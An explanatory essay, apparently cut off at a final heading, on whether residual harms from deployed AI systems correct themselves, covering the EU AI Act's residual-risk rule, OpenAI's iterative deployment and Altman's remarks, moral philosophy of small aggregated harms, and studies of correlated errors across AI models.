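# Will the remaining harms of AI correct themselves? How to test the argument

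## What the self-correction arguments claim

Developers release AI systems with both known and unknown faults. As precautions, they train the systems to refuse certain requests, test them before release, limit who can use them and watch for misuse. The harm that remains despite the safeguards in place before and during release is called *residual harm*. Many people hold that it needs no special attention because errors will even out, the damage will spread too thin to matter, people will get used to the technology, or somebody will fix the problem once it shows. These are self-correction arguments, and people usually conclude from them that developers should release a system now.

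*Self-correction* means a fall in harm that happens without a new, deliberate effort by the party that caused it, or through the ordinary working of markets, law and institutions. The second part of the definition is broad. It includes a company repairing its product to keep its customers, because nobody had to arrange that effort specially. An emergency programme that a government has to create for one particular harm does not count.

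### A legal standard for what remains

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, already has a rule about remaining harms. It puts heavy duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope, lists systems that evaluate whether a person is creditworthy among them. Under Article 9(5), as worded in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must design risks out as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those that design cannot remove, and give the organisations that use the system the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. With credit software, the residual risk might be that the system still rejects a small share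 of solvent applicants.

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act gives no number for how small the remaining risk must be. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads it as a version of the safety engineering rule "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the provider keeps reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. He finds no numeric thresholds in the Act for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, so developers, standards bodies and regulators will have to work out acceptable levels over time. On his reading, a provider that cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level should not deploy the system. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved their start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, according to Leaseurope, to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. White & Case's *EU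 AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

Article 9(5) concerns how large the remaining risk is, whereas a self-correction argument predicts how the remaining harm will change. A provider could therefore reasonably judge a risk acceptable even if the resulting harm never fades. The Act relies on deliberate effort by providers, who must keep reviewing the risks throughout the system's life, using data they gather after it reaches the market. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which probably leaves out much of what happens when millions of people rely on similar systems at once.

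### Four arguments that people run together

"It will sort itself out" can mean at least four things, and each of them fails under different conditions.

A navigation app may underestimate a journey by three minutes on some mornings and overestimate it by three minutes on others, but over a year its estimates come out about right. This is *averaging*, in which errors in different directions cancel when many are combined. Averaging does not reduce *systematic error*, the part of an error that is in the same direction every time, such as the app's failure to allow for parking. It also works badly for *correlated errors*, which tend to occur together, as when every driver in town follows the same app to the same closed bridge.

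A different argument is that harm spreads thin. Suppose a phone company overcharges its ten million customers by a million dollars in total. Each loses ten cents, and few will notice. *Dilution* means spreading a given amount of harm over more people, so that each bears less. It need not lower the total, and here it doesn't, since the company still has the million dollars.

Another argument is that people and institutions adapt. As a technology spreads into actual use, a process called *technology diffusion*, they change their habits, rules and defences until the harm falls. For example, teachers whose pupils hand in homework written by a chatbot can move the essay into the classroom, even if the chatbot's developer does nothing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a well-known case for expecting society to have time to adapt.

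Finally, somebody may repair the damage afterwards, as a carmaker does when it recalls cars with faulty brakes. With AI, *later correction* means withdrawing or retraining a model, changing a rule, or compensating the people harmed. Somebody must have a reason to act, and often nobody does when the harm is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. The fix must also be able to repair the damage, which new brakes can't do for a driver who has already crashed.

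An imaginary case shows how these arguments differ. A chatbot gives a million people the same slightly wrong advice about the dose of a common painkiller. The errors don't average out, because they are all in the same direction. Each user's added risk may be tiny, but a million tiny risks can still put people in hospital. Pharmacists might learn to warn customers, and the developer might retrain the model. So anyone who says this harm will correct itself is relying on the pharmacists or the developer, and should have some evidence about them. Evidence that forecasting errors cancel in large groups wouldn't support the claim.

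Harms also differ in how they change over time. Suppose credit software wrongly marks some people as bad risks. The lender pays to handle their complaints and recovers the money by charging every customer a slightly higher fee, so that cost is diluted. The wrong mark may stay in a person's file for years, in which case the harm persists and its *decay rate*, the share of an existing harm that disappears in each period, is close to zero. Or the mark may lead to a refused loan, then a missed rent payment, then a worse mark. This is a *compounding harm*, one that produces further harm and so can grow even if the software never makes another mistake. These patterns can overlap. A ten-cent overcharge that recurs every month is both thinly spread and persistent, and people who call it trivial are usually considering only the ten cents. The extreme case of persistence is *lock-in*, a state that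 tends to preserve itself for a very long time and is hard to leave.

### OpenAI's doctrine of learning from release

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a doctrine of adapting and correcting later. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), concedes that the company will not get everything right and promises that it "will learn quickly and course-correct". OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment. It releases a system, sees how people use and misuse it, lets society adjust, and uses the lessons to build the next system. Altman traces the method to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI hesitated to release. He now calls the worry about releasing them misplaced.

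OpenAI's undated statement *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fuller reasoning. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, to arrive in a single jump. On that view, it could only practise for the moment by treating weak systems with outsized caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

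This is a decent argument, but it depends heavily on the steps being small, because developers can't use an older system to practice handling a fault that first appears in the newest one. OpenAI concedes much of this. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it foresees models whose risks would be unacceptable even relative to their benefits, which it might test only in secure settings or offer only to trusted users. The GPT-2 story seems to show less than Altman claims. In his telling, the feared harm never came, so the episode is evidence that a developer can be too cautious, but it doesn't show that a developer can undo a harm that does come.

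People on both sides tend to overlook Altman's statement in *Our principles* that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He writes that the company must also make its systems safe and keep working on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend. He expects periods in which developers and governments will have to solve serious problems before going further. One of his examples is a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. He wants society-wide defences that work against any pathogen, which someone has to build deliberately.

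### "Some bad things happening"

In October 2026 Altman was blunter about the part of this view that tolerates harm. He told Politico's newsletter and podcast Decoded that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. He favoured "lighter-touch" regulation. *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) reports that he said this meant accepting some harm "as society figures out the resilience", which is the adaptation argument. He excluded "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

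Altman argued that people will do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with AI, so he would not give up the gains in exchange for a guarantee of no major hacks, misuse or scams. The alternative he described was a single laboratory that keeps the technology to itself and hands out the benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he also supports tough rules in some areas and backed a call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, for the industry to slow down its most advanced work. According to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic responded that the rules it proposes would apply only to the most advanced models.

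Altman's reason, that good uses far outnumber bad ones, is not a self-correction argument, because it gives no grounds for expecting the bad uses to do less damage next year. It may well be true, and on a simple sum of gains and losses it could justify release. But someone who loses her savings to a scam gets nothing back from a stranger's gain in productivity. Counting uses is also a poor way to weigh them if the damage from one hack can outweigh the benefit of a million helpful answers.

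Most of the critics objected to what Altman had left unspecified. According to The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders asked which bad things he meant, suggested possibilities including tens of millions of lost jobs, a surveillance state, a financial crisis and mass extinction, and called for a pause. Adam Carlson, a pollster, complained in a post included in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) that Altman had not specified what he was asking people to accept. That complaint is a little unfair, since Altman did name hacks, scams and misuse on one side of his line and loss of control on the other. But he didn't say how large the harms might be, and most of Sanders's list falls between the two. A surveillance state, for example, is neither a scam nor a loss of control to AI, and it could be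 very hard to dismantle.

Other critics asked who gets to decide. Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* recounts that JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, objected to Altman choosing on humanity's behalf. In *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?*, Aronoff (2026) objected even more to Altman's dominance of the debate than to his remark. The software company Proton joked that Altman would accept bad things as long as they happened to you, which illustrates the externality problem. Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, said that the companies don't know the limits of what they are unleashing. If he is right, nobody can reliably sort the tolerable harms from the catastrophic ones in advance, and Altman's exclusion of catastrophic harms protects people less than it seems to. Digital Trends also pointed out that minor failures can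 have much bigger consequences once AI systems take actions in the world.

### Which mistakes can people recover from?

Anthropic's position is closer to Altman's than their dispute suggests. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that humanity need not get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". Because training is imperfect, they argue, any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people must be able to find and correct these before they spread. They therefore ask Claude to give not undermining human oversight priority over its other values. They also think excessive caution has real downsides, much as Altman does.

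Both companies accept that people can tolerate mistakes they can recover from, and both release models on that basis. They also agree that losing control of AI would be a mistake people could not recover from, but they seem to differ over what else would be. In *Our principles*, Altman contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power widely. On that view, a laboratory that withholds a model to prevent scams may be making the mistake that is harder to reverse. Askell and colleagues are more concerned that a flawed model will spread before anyone catches the flaw, so they put more weight on keeping the means of correction intact beforehand.

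Neither formula specifies for whom a mistake has to be recoverable. Humanity can recover from a wave of fraud, thousands of wrongly refused mortgages, or even many deaths, but the people harmed may not. Most of the examples in Cybernews, such as wrong cancer diagnoses and pedestrians killed by driverless cars, are irreversible for the victim but survivable for society, which may be why Altman and his critics talked past each other. "Recoverable" also means only that the harm can be repaired, and whether anyone will repair it depends on the particular harm.

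For any one harm, it makes sense to start with how much of it there is and how it behaves when left alone, and only then to ask about repairs. Errors that cancel need no one to fix them, and nobody can tell whether a repair will come in time without knowing how fast the harm grows. That gives the following order:

1. Does spreading the harm over many people reduce the total, or only each person's share?
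2. Do the errors point in different directions, so that they cancel across users?
3. Left alone, does the harm fade, persist or grow?
4. Does anyone who could fix it have a reason to?
5. Can a fix still reach the harm after release?
6. Will society adapt before most of the damage is done?
7. Does the effect last into the distant future?
8. Given those answers and the cost of waiting, should the developer release now, release in stages or wait?

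## Checking whether a harm shrinks when it is spread over many people

Spreading a harm over many people makes each person's share smaller, but the total harm may fall, stay the same or rise, depending on how damage grows with exposure.

Call the total exposure D. It could be grams of a poison, dollars lost or hours wasted. If N people share it equally, each gets D/N. Let f(x) be the damage that an exposure of x does to one person. The total damage is then:

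N × f(D/N)

Suppose D is 100, and compare one person who bears all of it with ten people who bear 10 each.

| Damage from an exposure of x | One person bears 100 | Ten people bear 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| x squared | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| x | 100 | 100 |
| Square root of x | 10 | About 32 |
| None up to 20, then 1 for each further unit | 80 | 0 |

Spreading exposure over more people reduces the total damage if damage grows as the square of exposure, because the last few units do the most damage and no one's exposure gets that high. If damage grows as the square root, the first few units do the most damage, so spreading the exposure over ten people increases the total by giving each of them those first units. In the last row, exposure below a threshold does no damage, so enough spreading removes the harm.

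However, a threshold protects people less than the table suggests, because it applies to a person's total exposure. If each of the ten people already has 15 units from other sources, another 10 puts them each 5 over the limit, and the total damage is 50 instead of zero.

### What happens with pollutants

A heater that leaks carbon monoxide into a closed bedroom can kill the person asleep there, while the same amount of gas released outdoors hurts nobody. Whether spreading radiation over more people reduces the harm depends on which harm one counts. A dose that would kill one person within weeks makes nobody sick soon afterward if a thousand people share it, but it may still give some of them cancer years later.

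Most regulators assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level, as Wigle and Lanphear (2005) explain in *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*. On that assumption, spreading a given dose over more people changes who gets cancer but not how many do. For other toxic effects, regulators usually assume that doses below some threshold are safe.

The epidemiologist Bruce Lanphear (2017), in *Low-level toxicity of chemicals*, argues that both assumptions are wrong for several common pollutants, because damage rises fastest at the lowest doses. In a pooled study of children, a rise in blood lead from under 1 to 30 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 9.2 IQ points, 6.2 of them over the first 10 micrograms. At face value, these figures mean that one child at 30 micrograms per decilitre loses 9.2 points, while three children at 10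 lose a total of 18.6.

Benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, shows a similar pattern. Lanphear cites pooled studies of workers in which the lower of two exposures raised the risk of leukaemia by 52 percent, and an exposure four times as large raised it by 111 percent. So four times the exposure roughly doubled the extra risk, which fits a square-root curve. The estimate for the lower exposure is very uncertain, though, with a plausible range from 8 to 115 percent.

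*Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* disputes this reading, defending thresholds for harms other than cancer and warning that hastily assuming some risk at every dose would damage the credibility of risk analysis. Lanphear concedes that nobody knows the mechanism behind most of these curves. In his own pooled data, the relationship was a straight line among children with less than 7.5 micrograms of lead. But more than a dozen studies have found that the harm from lead rises most steeply at the lowest doses. According to *Risks to human health from ammunition-derived lead in Europe*, health authorities also used to set a tolerable intake but later accepted that they couldn't identify a safe one.

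The shape of the curve also affects how far a government should reduce exposure. If there is a threshold, further reductions are pointless once everyone is below it, as *Testing the Dose–Response Specification in Epidemiology* explains in the case of lead. If the curve is steepest near zero, the last reductions do the most good. David Bellinger, a Harvard professor whom Lanphear cites, estimated that American children born over a six-year period lose 23 million IQ points to lead. Protecting only the 500,000 children above the official action level would save about 3 million of those points, because most of the loss falls on children with lower exposure.

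Some pollutants don't stay diluted. For decades a chemical factory in Minamata, Japan, discharged mercury compounds into a bay, where the seawater diluted them. Small organisms absorbed the mercury, fish ate the organisms and stored it, and families who lived on the fish took it in at much higher concentrations. Thousands of people suffered nerve damage, and many died.

### Harms too small to notice

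Somebody who accepts that the total harm hasn't fallen may still think it doesn't matter, because nobody notices their share. The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this idea in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, with each victim wired to a machine. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turned the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. None of these "Harmless Torturers" makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, yet every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers as much as before.

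Each torturer has diluted his contribution as far as he can, but this helps nobody because all the others have done the same. The formula gives the same result if ten factories each spread 100 units of poison over the same ten people. Each person takes in 10 units from each factory, or 100 in total, so a threshold of 20 protects no one. When a company says its product adds little to each person's exposure, it therefore matters how many other companies could truthfully say the same.

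Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people even if none of them could notice those effects. An obvious objection is that a pain hasn't got worse if nobody can feel it getting worse. Parfit answered with a case about thirst. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men, who share it equally. Once each man has a tenth of a pint, he can't notice another thousandth of a pint. If an unnoticeable change never relieves thirst, then none of the remaining 900 pints relieves it, and a man who drinks a whole pint is no better off than one who drinks a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Parfit inferred that pain can change by less than a person can detect, just as people can be slightly wrong about their other experiences.

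For readers who reject that, he also argued that even if no single torturer harms anyone, each acts wrongly because together they inflict great suffering. This argument has held up less well. Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why somebody whose act makes no difference should count as a member of the group that does the harm. Parfit himself gave the argument up in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, where he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

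His more ordinary examples don't depend on any of this. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each, and they lose that time whether or not they notice. The total delay is 33 minutes, which may be far more than the commuter saves. If most people drive, everyone has a long delay every day. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) takes up the same question for the many people whom the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak may have harmed only slightly.

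### Does each small contribution make a difference?

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Shelly Kagan, 2011) describes a factory whose chimney is so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of its poison. One molecule makes no difference to anyone's health, but there are thousands of such factories, and people fall ill. Each owner can apparently say his own factory is harmless.

Kagan thinks the owner is usually overlooking a small chance of doing a lot of damage. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order. On average, each purchase therefore adds one chicken to the order, as if the butcher replaced every bird he sold. This is true for any crate size, since a 1 in T chance of adding T chickens always averages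 one chicken.

The torturers seem harder to handle this way, because by assumption no turn of the switch is noticeable. Kagan also rejects Parfit's idea that pain can get worse unnoticed, and argues that the case is impossible. If we ask the victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting from 0 to 1,000, the answer is no at the start and yes at the end. It must therefore change at some step, and at that step the victim can tell the difference. So each torturer risks causing a noticeable change.

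Nefsky's reply, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), challenges the idea that there must be a tipping point. Overfishing can ruin a lake without the removal of any particular fish having ruined it. She compares the victim to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. Near the boundary, the meter may flip because of some mechanical quirk, and it might have flipped at that moment even without the last increase. Similarly, a change in the victim's answer doesn't prove that the latest turn of the switch hurt.

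*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post that quotes her argument, replies that only the word "healthy" is vague. The lake's ability to restock itself comes in degrees, and each fish taken lowers it a little. It also argues that the meter, given its exact quirks at that moment, must have some lowest voltage at which it flips, so one of the increases was decisive even if it wasn't the last. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Nefsky found serious gaps in Kagan's argument, but thinks the best theories of vagueness imply that a threshold exists. That threshold may be imperceptible, though, and if only perceptible differences matter, crossing it may do no harm that counts.

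Even where real tipping points exist, the chance that one act makes a difference may be much lower than Kagan's 1 in T. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky discusses Mark Budolfson's argument that if one car trip pushes emissions over some dangerous level, other people's emissions would have done so an instant later anyway. She thinks that leaves only a tiny chance of making things worse, perhaps too small to outweigh the pleasure of the drive. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she answers that an act can help bring about a result without deciding whether it happens.

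For AI, this dispute matters most when a harm has many small sources, such as thousands of websites that each publish a few pages of unreliable AI-written text. One site's pages may do some harm, though not necessarily a proportional share of the total. A developer whose model wastes the time of ten million people can much less easily claim to do no harm, because its own decision causes the whole loss. A regulator who can change what all the websites do only needs to consider the total harm.

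### When spreading a loss is a real gain

People who buy insurance are right to want their losses spread, because most households can absorb a small loss easily but a large one only with great hardship. Their damage curve therefore gets steeper as the loss grows.

Suppose a thousand households each have $200,000 in wealth, and one loses a $180,000 house in a fire. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the logarithm of its wealth, so that losing half its wealth is equally bad for a rich household or a poor one. A household that bears the fire alone loses about 2.3 units of welfare. If all thousand households pay $180 each instead, they lose about 0.9 units in total. Sharing the loss reduces the hardship by about 60 percent, even though the house is still gone.

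The result depends on everyone having $180 to spare. A family with only $300 would lose 0.92 units by paying its share, slightly more than the other 999 households would lose combined.

Insurance also pays the person whose house burned down, whereas spreading a harm usually compensates no one. A faulty billing system that takes $180 from each of a thousand customers doesn't save anyone from a larger loss. But if AI companies added a small fee to every subscription and used the money to compensate people whom their products seriously injured, they would be spreading harm the way insurers do.

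### Refusing to add trivial harms together

There is also a moral argument for caring less about thinly spread harms, even when the total is large. T. M. Scanlon made it with a case that Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by going off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks it should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

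If Scanlon is right, a developer may impose small annoyances on any number of users to prevent a grave harm to one person. Many philosophers hold a moderate version, which Francis (2024) calls partial aggregation in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. On this view, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

Parfit objected that such choices go badly when people repeat them. According to *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), he considered the view that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of others another minute. If a community of a million people made that choice a million times, with a different person getting the year each time, everyone would gain a year but lose about a million minutes, which is nearly two years. This is a strong objection to using the rule as a standing policy, and companies that release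 software every few weeks are setting policies. Zhang (2024) notes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon himself later said he had been under no illusion that he had solved the problem of adding up harms.

A small risk of a grave harm is also different from a trivial harm. Francis imagines a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers, so each faces a risk of only 1 in 10,000. If we treated each risk as trivial, like a headache, we should save one Californian from certain death and let the 800 die. Francis rejects that conclusion, and anyone running a health service could hardly accept it. So a company may be able to use Scanlon's argument to excuse annoying its users, but not to excuse giving each of them a small chance of dying.

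### Questions to ask about an AI harm

Whether spreading shrinks a particular AI harm depends on how the damage grows with exposure, who would suffer most from a given amount, and how evenly the exposure is shared. Unevenness can undo most of the benefit of spreading. If ten people share 100 units of exposure, but one of them gets 91 and the others get 1 each, the average is still 10. If damage grows as the square of exposure, the total damage is then 8,290, compared with 1,000 if everyone had an equal share.

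Suppose an update to an AI assistant makes ten million people spend two extra minutes a week checking its answers. Together they lose about 333,000 hours a week, the working time of more than 8,000 full-time employees. For most of them, the harm is probably close to proportional to the time lost, perhaps with a small threshold, since someone who checks while waiting for a kettle to boil loses nothing. Spreading the harm has therefore done little to reduce the total. A few people will be harmed much more, such as a nurse who needs the answer in an emergency. Scanlon's argument supports accepting the lost minutes if the extra checking catches dangerous medical mistakes, but not if the developer made the update only to save on computing costs.

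Suppose the bad advice about painkillers from the previous section puts ten of the million users in hospital, an average risk of 1 in 100,000. Everyone might run about that risk, or only the 10,000 users with liver disease might be in danger, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up in hospital. The average is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell them apart without breaking the figures down by medical condition. Exposure is probably uneven too, because people in chronic pain ask about painkillers more often and may take the wrong dose every day. Someone with both liver disease and chronic pain could be in serious danger even though the average risk is tiny.

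## Checking whether errors cancel out across users

A bank's software wrongly refuses a loan to an applicant who could repay it and wrongly lends the same amount to somebody who can't. The bank has made as many loans as it should have, so the two mistakes offset each other in its totals. But the first applicant still has no loan, and the second has a debt she can't pay.

Averaging only helps with a quantity that somebody adds up, such as a driver's travel time over a year. Some errors must also be too high and others too low, and they must be largely independent, so that knowing one error doesn't help to predict the next. Many AI harms fail the first condition because nobody can usefully add them up. For example, a false alarm for one patient doesn't help another patient whose tumour the software missed.

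### Large numbers make errors predictable

If a chatbot gives a billion answers and 0.1 percent of them are wrong, it gives about a million wrong answers. If the errors are independent, the actual count will almost always be within about 3,000 of a million. That predictability helps an insurer set premiums or a hospital plan for extra patients, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors.

The law of large numbers implies that the share of wrong answers settles close to 0.1 percent as the number of answers increases. People sometimes cite the law as if it made errors go away, but ten billion answers would still include about ten million errors. A company can therefore truthfully report a low and stable error rate while the number of people it harms rises as it gains customers.

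### How much error is left in an average

Three numbers determine how well errors average out. The first is the systematic error, b. The spread, s, is the typical size of the random part. The correlation, r, measures how closely the random parts of any two errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The expected squared error of the mean of n errors is then:

b² + s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

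We can derive this by first squaring the sum of the random parts. On average, each of the n errors contributes s², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different errors contributes r × s². Dividing by n² gives s² × (r + (1 − r)/n). The systematic error is the same in every case, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and it adds b².

As the number of users, n, grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but b² and r × s² stay the same.

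Suppose a repair company uses an AI tool to predict how long each of a million jobs will take. The predictions are 2 minutes too short on average (b = 2), and their errors have a spread of 10 minutes (s = 10).

| Typical error, in minutes | r = 0 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic part of the average | 2 | 2 |
| Random part of the average | 0.01 | About 3.2 |
| Both parts of the average together | About 2.0 | About 3.7 |
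| A single prediction | About 10.2 | About 10.2 |

If the errors are independent, the random part almost vanishes over a million jobs. A correlation of only 0.1 between errors makes it more than 300 times as large. With that correlation, the first hundred jobs reduce the random part to 3.3 minutes, and the other 999,900 reduce it little further. A million such errors average out only about as well as ten independent ones.

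Only the bottom row of the table matters to customers. The company plans its working hours from the average, but each customer depends on the prediction for her own job, which is typically off by about 10 minutes no matter how many other customers there are. Even for the company, the 2-minute systematic error adds up to more than 33,000 hours over a million jobs.

A developer can look for correlation by comparing batches of predictions. If the errors are independent, the average error of 10,000 predictions should vary by only about 0.1 minutes from day to day. Swings of 3 minutes would suggest that something, perhaps the weather or a change to the software, is affecting a whole day's predictions. Systematic error doesn't show up this way, because it is the same every day. To find it, the developer has to compare the predictions with what happened. This comparison is easy for repair jobs but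 much harder for advice about a marriage or a career.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Averaging can also improve yes-or-no judgements. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if the members of a group judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When each member has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time in a group of three and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

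The theorem also works in reverse. If each member has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time. On a trick question that misleads most people, the majority is more likely to be wrong in a larger group.

Independence matters as much here as in the formula. If all 101 members follow the same chatbot's advice, and the chatbot is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is also right 60 percent of the time, no more often than a single member would be.

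Chatbot users mostly make separate decisions. A jury reaches one verdict, so the members who get it right can outvote those who get it wrong. But when a million people each ask a chatbot about their own rash and act on the answer, the correct answers some people get don't help those who get wrong ones.

### Different models often give the same wrong answer

An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies, which should help if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do. The researchers collected 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

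Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. So for each pair of models, the researchers looked only at the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picking.

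Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Buying a second model from a different company may therefore provide a much less independent check than it seems to.

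The 60 percent figure isn't the r in the formula, and it doesn't show that the models learned their mistakes from a common source. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If good models give only the most plausible wrong answers, they will agree more often when they err, even if their developers have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Whatever the reason for the agreement, it makes a second model less useful to a user who wants a second opinion.

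The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. If the trend toward shared mistakes has continued, more of their remaining mistakes will be shared. A separate study by Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

### People whom every system fails

Three companies are hiring, and the same ten excellent candidates apply to each. Each company wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offer. If each company rejects a different pair, everybody gets at least one offer. The error rate is 20 percent either way. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and studies how often people get a wrong result from every system available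 to them.

The study used tests of nine commercial systems between 2020 and 2022, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three of the systems recognised spoken commands, three identified emotions in faces, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. On one set of recordings, the three speech systems failed 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9 percent. In all eleven datasets, the systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

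The result from Toups and colleagues shows that when one system fails someone and she switches to a competitor, the competitor is more likely to fail her too than its overall error rate suggests. It doesn't show that the companies copied one another's faults, because some of those recordings may have been hard for any listener. Toups and colleagues deliberately didn't adjust for difficulty, since what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, or for a person.

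They also examined what happened when a system improved, which is evidence about whether competition among developers corrects these errors. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system for judging texts improved on one dataset. It fixed 78 cases that all three systems had failed, but it also newly failed 78 cases that the other two were already failing, so the number of texts that all three systems failed didn't fall. Only about 10 percent of all the improvements in the study were on cases that both competing systems failed, although such cases made up 27 percent of those the improving system could have fixed, so most of the benefit went to people who already had an alternative that worked.

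People's errors can be correlated too. When Toups and colleagues compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin disease, the doctors were even more likely than the models to all be right or all be wrong about the same image. So replacing doctors with several different models wouldn't necessarily make errors more correlated. But only the models' results coincided more on darker skin than on lighter skin, so a patient with darker skin whom one model misdiagnosed would have had less to gain from trying another than a patient with lighter skin.

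In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a mathematical model of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. If two firms rank job applicants separately, the second may notice a good applicant the first one missed, but if both use the same ranking, the second repeats the first one's mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can lead firms to make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement.

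Kim and colleagues later tested such ideas with language models and real résumés. In one simulation, 20 firms with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, around 20 percent got none. If every firm used the same model, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would pick the same quarter. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

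Applicants who miss out on an interview in this simulation can still get a job, though. In 2024 Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argued that a shared algorithm could help applicants on average. If every firm wants the same few people, those people get several offers and choose the one they like best. The other firms then move down the list to fill their vacancies. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated 60 applicants competing for one job at each of 30 firms. Applicants who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better when all the firms used one model.

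The firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection would have, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it. This favours using good models even if they make similar errors. However, 30 of the 60 applicants go without a job whichever models the firms use. If every firm keeps using the same model, the same people are likely to be rejected again the next time they apply, whereas random errors would give them another chance.

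### When a model gives different answers to the same question

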